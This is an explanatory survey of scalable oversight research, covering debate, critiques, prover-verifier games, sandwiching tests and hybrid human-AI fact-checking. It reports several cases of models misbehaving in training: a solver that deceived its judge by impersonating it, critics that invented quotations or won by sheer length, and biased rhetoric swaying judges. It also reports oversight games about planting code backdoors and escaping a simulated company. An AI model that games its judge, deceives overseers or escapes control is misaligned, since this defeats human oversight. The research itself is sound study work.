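Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation problems need, makes the argument precise. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate a judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate it is, the value claimed for it and the values of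 its two inputs:

bits read = log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. The second debater can point to any mistake the first has made, and if there is no mistake, every accusation fails. The paper extends this technique, known as cross-examination, to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

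The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. The judge can check a gate by applying an exact rule, but has to use judgement on a step such as "the sample was large enough". Even if honesty can always win, training might not find the honest strategy.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a liar can break a simple question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false, and the opponent will know there must be a mistake but be unable to find it. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it arose in experiments. The liar wins if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to an error, but rejecting every long argument that the opponent doubts would also reject many true ones.

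Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in the paper with the software example, changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

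The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. If the prover can't locate it either, the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins on average. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover.

In exchange, some true arguments fail. Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, each 99% likely to be true. If it needs all of them to be true, it might never succeed, because the errors could be related in such a way that exactly one subclaim is false every time. If it needs only 60 of them to be true, it fails only when at least 41 are false. On average only one is false, so the chance of that is at most 1 in 41, or about 2%, even if the errors are related. The method accepts only arguments that still succeed when the probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability, so an honest prover needs an argument with some redundancy,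 such as a program with many overlapping tests.

The proof guarantees that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover even without stability. The main theorem originally had an error in its definition of stability. Later co-authors found the error, and a July 2026 version corrects it. These results are still theoretical and assume that people judge the final questions correctly.

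### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most early experiments used stories from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Short debates did not improve accuracy when the judge lacked full access to the story. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote a story hidden from the judge. But when the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used hidden stories, to train debaters against copies of themselves. Some of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments probably came from showing the judge relevant passages, which doesn't require a debate.

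Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers also used AI judges.

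| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement among people is encouraging, but their accuracy started below 50%. A debate that only made them doubt their beliefs and guess would have raised it to 50%, so about half of the gain might have come from doubt alone. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, so each figure comes from only some of them. Their accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on a related question that the debate had not covered, but that difference could easily be chance.

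Style can also affect who wins a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If an honest debater would normally win 60% of the time, an effect of that size would cut this to about 51% when only the dishonest debater's arguments are rewritten.

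The result shows that training could reward a debater for style. The researchers applied the styles to true and false accusations alike, so the result is not evidence that lies have an advantage. The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They found no statistically significant effect for any single style.

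*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Adding the critic improved verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, with its false positive rate falling by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before.

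The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions on questions with gold labels before using a critic. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add maths problems and report that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

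Further rounds of argument did not measurably change these verdicts. A single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost, so a developer who only wants better labels can probably start with that.

### Training with debate

If a developer uses debate for training, it has to keep improving the judge's verdicts even as the models learn to exploit the judge. In the most direct test so far, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a smaller, unchanging model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six of the eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

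Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge remained much more reliable and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded using the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers.

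The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to mislead. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers then penalised critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words, which prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not keep it honest, because attacking them earned more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then improved the judge's verdicts but not the critic's behaviour.

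Maths may be an easier subject than most, but this experiment was hard in another way, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so confirming a flaw was not always enough, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with a method that takes less compute. It generated many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then selected the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. On a set of programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting stronger critiques added no significant benefit. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs in Lean.

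The result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a critic not trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A solver trained for many steps can learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may not find those weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

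### Smaller questions and accumulating errors

Splitting a question into parts that people can judge also makes evaluation easier. OpenAI did this for book summaries. A model summarised short passages and then combined the summaries, so a person could judge each step without reading the whole book.

In recursive reward modelling, people also use AI help to train the AI helpers. In Leike's account, people first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone. They then use it to make harder judgments, such as whether a large program has bugs, and train a better assistant on those judgments, which helps with still harder ones. For example, if showing that a bug exists takes a complicated test, people may need another assistant to find mistakes in the test.

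It is hard to know when to trust an assistant, since at higher levels people can no longer check its work directly. Leike also worries that a model might recognise that a task is too hard for the current evaluators to judge and conclude that it can do as it likes. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of this process and do not know when a further step would be appropriate.

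Small errors can also add up. If an answer depends on n parts, each right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

chance that every part is right = pⁿ

If 100 parts are each 99% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is about 37%. At 99.9% reliability, it is about 90%. To guarantee at least a 95% chance even if the errors are related, a developer needs an error rate of at most 0.05% per part. These calculations assume that every part is essential, but overlapping parts can compensate for each other's errors, as the tests do in the stability example.

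Debate reduces the number of parts that a person has to judge. If a question splits into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again, there are 1,000 small questions. A person who checked them all with a 1% error rate would make about ten mistakes. In a debate, the judge follows one path and answers a single small question, so random errors would affect only about 1% of debates. But if the judge is consistently wrong about the same ten questions, a dishonest debater can learn to steer towards them. The developer still has to find out which small questions people get wrong.

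### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. The reading model trained on the oracle reward needed this kind of training because it explained its answers poorly. In a prover-verifier game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions for a smaller model, the verifier, to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and other researchers at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems in 2024. The verifier learned from known answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover played two roles: a helper, rewarded when the verifier accepted a right solution, and a deceiver, rewarded when it accepted a wrong one.

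The deceiver's solutions give the verifier, a small model, practice at spotting convincing mistakes. As the verifier improves, the helper has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from the deceiver's. The developer then uses the helper and discards the deceiver. In the study, people with limited time also became better at checking the helper's solutions, even though only the small model had checked them during training.

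This can reduce accuracy, because the prover gets little reward for a right answer that the verifier can't follow. Suppose one style of reasoning solves 80% of problems, but the verifier accepts only half of its right solutions. A simpler style solves 70%, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. The prover's average reward per problem is 0.40 with the first style and 0.63 with the second, so training favours the second even though its accuracy is ten percentage points lower. A developer could instead let one model find the answer and train another to explain it, provided the explanation really supports the answer.

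The method also needs questions with known answers to train the verifier. Elasky and colleagues add that such games optimise for how easy the reasoning is to follow, not for whether the conclusion is true. On questions without known answers, a clear argument may still be wrong in a way that the verifier's training didn't cover.

### The four kinds of help compared

| Kind of help | What it assumes | Best evidence | Typical failure |
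|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | People can confirm a flaw once a critic names it | Labellers found 45% of planted flaws with critiques and 27% without, according to Saunders and colleagues | The critic invents flaws or leaves out real ones |
| Debate | The honest side can expose a false argument, and the judge can recognise this | Accuracy stayed near its peak during training, according to Kenton and colleagues | A debater wins through style or false accusations |
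| Smaller questions | People can judge every part, alone or with a trustworthy assistant | The critique experiments support one level of help; evidence for several levels is lacking | Errors accumulate, or people share a mistake about one part |
| Checkable answers | Reasoning that a weak verifier can follow is also easier for people to check | People became better at checking school maths solutions in the OpenAI experiment | The prover gives up accuracy, or a clear argument is wrong |

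## Testing whether the help beats simply trusting the AI

Help for evaluators is worth having only if they judge better with it than they would by accepting whatever the AI says. Testing this requires questions that the evaluators can't answer without help, but whose answers someone else knows and can use to score their verdicts.

### The sandwich design

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than lay people but worse than experts. The lay people try to get reliable answers from the model by any method except asking experts or reading what experts have written. Once the lay people think they have succeeded, experts check the results, and the experts' own answers are treated as correct.

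For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model trained on good research, debunked studies and social media posts. Doctors would then grade the advice. If models come to know more than any expert, everyone will be in the same position as these lay people, and no expert will be able to report a failure. The aim is therefore to find a method that works on the first attempt.

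*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial at Anthropic that used a simplified version of the design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school, university and professional subjects. The other used the QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

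| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either people or the model alone. However, the study was small, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done better alone than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. Accuracy improved by less than a point between the first and second halves of the work, so this feedback probably explains little of the gain.

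Participants still accepted some confident falsehoods. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model, for instance by asking about each option separately in a fresh conversation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues obtained the transcripts for *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found reason to doubt that this produced the gain on exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that cross-examination did harm. But the pattern suggests that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

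A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose unaided participants knew the answers to a share k of the four-option exam questions and guessed at random on the others. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

and k is about 0.43. If they answered those questions themselves and accepted the model's answers to the remaining 57%, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

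They scored 0.754. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. On the reading questions, the same calculation gives 0.72, below the participants' 0.768. The transcripts for these questions showed no link between accuracy and conversation length, and participants described using the model to find passages they could then check, which is much closer to oversight.

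The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. If a later model answers 90% of the questions correctly, including every one that people can answer, the pair scores no higher than the model alone because the person no longer catches any mistakes.

### An experiment in law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on which lay people could do little better than guess. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had first read an argument for each option.

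The paired arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer after the model had first given a wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had simply changed its answer. A model that was consistently wrong, or good at deceiving, would give people fewer of these chances to find the right answer.

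For the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each of the two options was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and revised their estimate. They knew the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a last estimate.

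Half of them also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, one item offered two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed only in the verb, and the guidance suggested looking up the exact meaning of each one.

| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |
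| Reading GPT-4's answer, then researching | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research guidance | 73% |
| Researching without any AI help (10 people) | 73% |

The guidance did not improve results, and neither main group did better than accepting every answer would have. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about eight points, so it could have missed a small benefit. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. The other 39 earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, and among them the difference disappeared.

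Of the ten people who researched without AI, two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 participants in the main groups, while two others scored below 60%. Skill at research may matter more than this kind of guidance, but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### How research can strengthen a wrong belief

Two well-known biases could affect people who check an AI's work. Automation bias is a tendency to assume that a machine is right and to neglect evidence that it is wrong. Confirmation bias is a broader tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

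After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Their written explanations suggest why. Several had looked for information that contradicted the model, found none and concluded that it must be right. One still had no firm view after researching a legal question and sided with the AI, reasoning that it was usually correct.

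Checking an answer's claims one by one can mislead people because wrong answers also contain many true claims. An answer about surgery can describe the condition accurately and still choose the wrong operation. Suppose a claim checks out 90% of the time in right answers and 80% of the time in wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the odds in its favour start at 3 to 1. Confirming the claim raises them to

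3 × 0.9/0.8 = 3.4 to 1

or from 75% to 77%. An evaluator learns far more from a fact that distinguishes the two options. If such a fact turns up 90% of the time when the answer is right and 20% when it is wrong, finding it raises the probability to 93%, and failing to find it lowers the probability to 27%.

The guidance often failed to point people to facts of this kind. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On average, they thought 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a lay person towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

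Recchia and colleagues therefore say their results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. They gave lay judges two simple kinds of help on questions with two options. Stronger methods such as debate, or expert judges, might reduce the bias. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which could probably write better guidance. But current models also make fewer mistakes, which gives evaluators more reason to stop looking for them.

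Hiding the AI's answer would not always solve the problem, because an evaluator may guess it. For example, someone checking whether a very capable model is safe can easily assume that it will do well on safety too.

### What to compare the help with

People usually see one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this situation to consultancy, the single-adviser format that many debate studies use for comparison. In those studies, researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. This lets them measure right and wrong cases with equal precision, but it makes trusting the AI look much worse than it would be in practice.

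To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a judge who hears a debate accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, while a judge who hears only one adviser accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 15% of the wrong ones. Each question has two options, so rejecting the wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| AI's own accuracy | Always trusting the AI | Judge with one adviser | Judge with a debate |
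|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 78% |

The judges behave in the same way in every row, but debate goes from 20 points better than trusting the AI to 12 points worse. In general, for an AI with accuracy a,

gain over trusting the AI = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers rejected) − a × (share of right answers rejected)

A judge can be useful even when always trusting the AI would be more accurate overall. In the bottom row, always trusting the AI means accepting ten wrong answers out of 100, while the judge with a debate accepts only four but also rejects 18 right ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer is very harmful. If the verdicts are used for training, accepting everything gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing. Developers who need answers to act on should therefore compare the judge's accuracy with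 that of always trusting the AI. Those who need a training reward should look mainly at how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a more realistic baseline. The model argues for the answer it would give on its own, and the judge decides whether to accept it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open consultancy with debate, using AI judges. When the stronger model could choose its own answer, it chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions with images.

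Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the answers to defend, though they called that version of consultancy a weak baseline. When the model chose which answer to defend, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate on the hidden-text questions, and debate had no consistent advantage on the other tasks. But judges caught the model's mistakes much more often with debate. A single adviser was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on the judges' verdicts could reinforce the model's errors.

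Running a test in which the AI is wrong half the time and adjusting the totals afterwards isn't enough. Judges in the 2024 study did worse on wrong answers the model had chosen than on wrong answers the researchers had assigned, probably because models choose wrongly on harder questions. People who expect the AI to be wrong half the time may also be more suspicious than people who know it is usually right.

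The term has a stricter meaning in Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which introduced it. There, the developer trains the model to choose an answer and argue for it as convincingly as possible, rewarding it for how much it convinces the judge, and then adopts the answers it chooses. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even a deceptive model gets more reward by arguing for the truth. One reader objected that the truth may not have this advantage with a single adviser, because a lay judge could find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments together.

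Recchia and colleagues used the version without this training, which should be easier to beat. Even so, they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model. In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger points out that this baseline, open consultancy, can extract what a model believes but cannot catch the model's honest mistakes.

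### People and AI in other kinds of work

Outside oversight research, too, people working with AI often fail to beat the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

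The result depended on which was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments in their review used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

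Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which matters most when the AI is better at the task than the people overseeing it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The studies could also measure success by speed or creative quality, and the researchers' own checks on the agents' work were small.

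Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that this division of labour was the cause. Practice may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that most had not given participants the feedback they needed to learn when the AI was reliable. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants received feedback on outcomes, and with losses when they did not. Evaluators could practise with feedback on questions that have gold labels, but what they learn there about a model's mistakes may not apply to questions without such labels.

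### As the gap in ability grows

Testing today's models reveals little about future ones unless the test measures how the benefit changes with ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with games in which one AI model plays an overseer and another tries to defeat it. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. This scale applies the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games.

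The researchers then measured how skill in each role rises with general ability, using Chatbot Arena ratings for general ability. Skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises, and may level off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

Overseers and the AIs they oversee can improve at different rates. In debates about common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In a game about hidden malicious code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. A good oversight method should therefore give the overseer both an initial advantage and the larger benefit from any increase in ability.

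They also considered chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure accumulates over the chain. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
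| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further with stronger systems. The figure for debate may also be less impressive than it looks, because Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on a design in which the judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. None of the games had human judges, and a simulated escape is very different from a real attempt. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the method of plotting success against the gap in ability.

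### A checklist for testing help

- Include a deference baseline. Score the strategy of accepting every AI answer on the same questions, and add groups of people who see the AI's answer without further help and who research the question without AI.
- Use realistic error rates. Let the model choose its own answers, and tell evaluators truthfully how reliable it is. A model that is wrong 5% of the time needs about 1,000 questions to produce 50 mistakes, so a test with a few dozen questions cannot show whether people catch them.
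- Split the results by whether the AI was right. Report how many wrong answers evaluators accepted and how many right answers they rejected, along with their confidence before and after the help.
- Repeat the test on harder tasks, up to the limit of what experts can reliably mark. Help that works on questions people can nearly answer alone may fail on the rest.
- Repeat it with stronger models and evaluators of the same ability. If the benefit shrinks as the gap widens, test the help again before relying on it for the next model.

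## Dividing the rating between people and an AI rater

Even where an AI is better than people on average, people may be better on some cases. One way to use this is to have an AI rater, a model that gives the verdict itself, judge every case, and then have people judge those where its confidence is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this method, called confidence-based hybridization, at Google DeepMind. The raters had to decide whether sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were factually accurate.

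In *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers gave three reasons for choosing the task. Factual errors are a real safety problem, people already find them hard to catch, and accuracy is less a matter of opinion than quality is.

The test set had 1,918 sentences. Three trained fact-checkers rated each one, and their majority verdict was the gold label. The raters in the experiments were crowdworkers who could search the web. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

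### From fifty verdicts to a confidence score

The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, copied the most relevant quotations, and explained whether they supported the claim. It rated the sentence accurate only if every claim was accurate.

In one of the study's examples, a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C makes two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they contain a useful amount. The AI rater accepts both because it finds one source that lists an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries.

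The researchers ran this process 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded runs with formatting faults, leaving an average of about 33. The majority verdict of these runs became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. For example, the confidence is 0.61 if 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate, and 0.91 if 30 do. The score can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible verdicts.

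The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, even though they came from counting votes rather than from a reward for honest confidence like the one described earlier. For example, when confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

### The arithmetic of handing cases over

In the first experiment, 475 people rated the sentences without help, and each sentence received five or six ratings on average. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 80.6%, though an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority. Both majority figures are below the AI's 87.7%. The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the human majority's on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences can be calculated from the rest of the table.

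| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Majority of people | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |

The 280 sentences were harder for both, but the AI's accuracy dropped much further. The gain from handing them over is

gain over the AI alone = share handed over × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

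Here that is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. People had to rate only 15% of the sentences to get it.

This method cannot fix errors in the AI's higher-confidence verdicts, because no person would check them. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125 were in those verdicts, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people would check. Even perfect human raters would have raised the total only to 93.5%.

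Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they tested it on, a weakness they acknowledge. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of those sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The gain did not depend on that exact value, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. In later experiments, new human ratings again produced a gain at 0.62, but the sentences and AI verdicts were the same, so these experiments don't show how well the threshold would work on new material.

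### What the raters should see

The people who take over from the AI rater can also use its report. The AI is less accurate than they are on these 280 sentences, which makes its help look unpromising, but its searches may have found something useful even when its conclusion was wrong.

To learn which parts of the report help, the researchers ran ten experiments, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the report. As Bridgers pointed out in the talk, an overall gain in accuracy can hide harm, so the results have to be split by whether the AI was right. Raters over-rely on the AI if they are less accurate than unaided raters where it is wrong. Under-reliance is how far their accuracy falls below 100% where the AI is right.

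The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. A dash means no statistically significant difference from unaided raters.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
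| Debate | 64.9% | – | – |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they did worse than a coin toss, judging by the other figures in the row. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm, but showing it with the AI's confidence score did.

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that made raters more accurate where the AI was right without making them less accurate where it was wrong. Raters who were shown the quotations had to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations could be sound even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

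In the debate condition, raters saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The reports made no significant difference in either case, so raters may have mostly ignored them. Raters had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, the debaters could not answer each other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The result is weak evidence about the longer debates in the experiments described earlier.

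Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate their over-reliance on the AI. The researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided raters improved to 67.1% accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still scored much lower.

The evidence-only groups had too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so the researchers repeated that condition with more people. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. Using the majority verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, about 3.6 points above the AI alone. Five raters who were each right 75% of the time and erred independently would reach about 90% by majority vote, so these raters probably found many of the same sentences difficult.

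The 91.3% figure overstates how much the evidence helped, because people who had already practised in the earlier experiments could take part in the repeat. The comparison between separate groups, 73.3% against 67.3%, is a fairer test. Its p-value was 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with unaided raters. Even if no kind of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. The advantage of evidence alone is plausible but not yet well established.

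In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In an earlier study that gave links to outside pages, participants clicked on at least one only 22 to 28% of the time. In the 2026 experiment, adding a written explanation did not make participants significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence protected them against this mistake.

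Showing people an AI's verdict can also work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave law students debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. The students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. Those who saw an AI's recommendations, with quotations from the case files, were 5.3 points more accurate than the others and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

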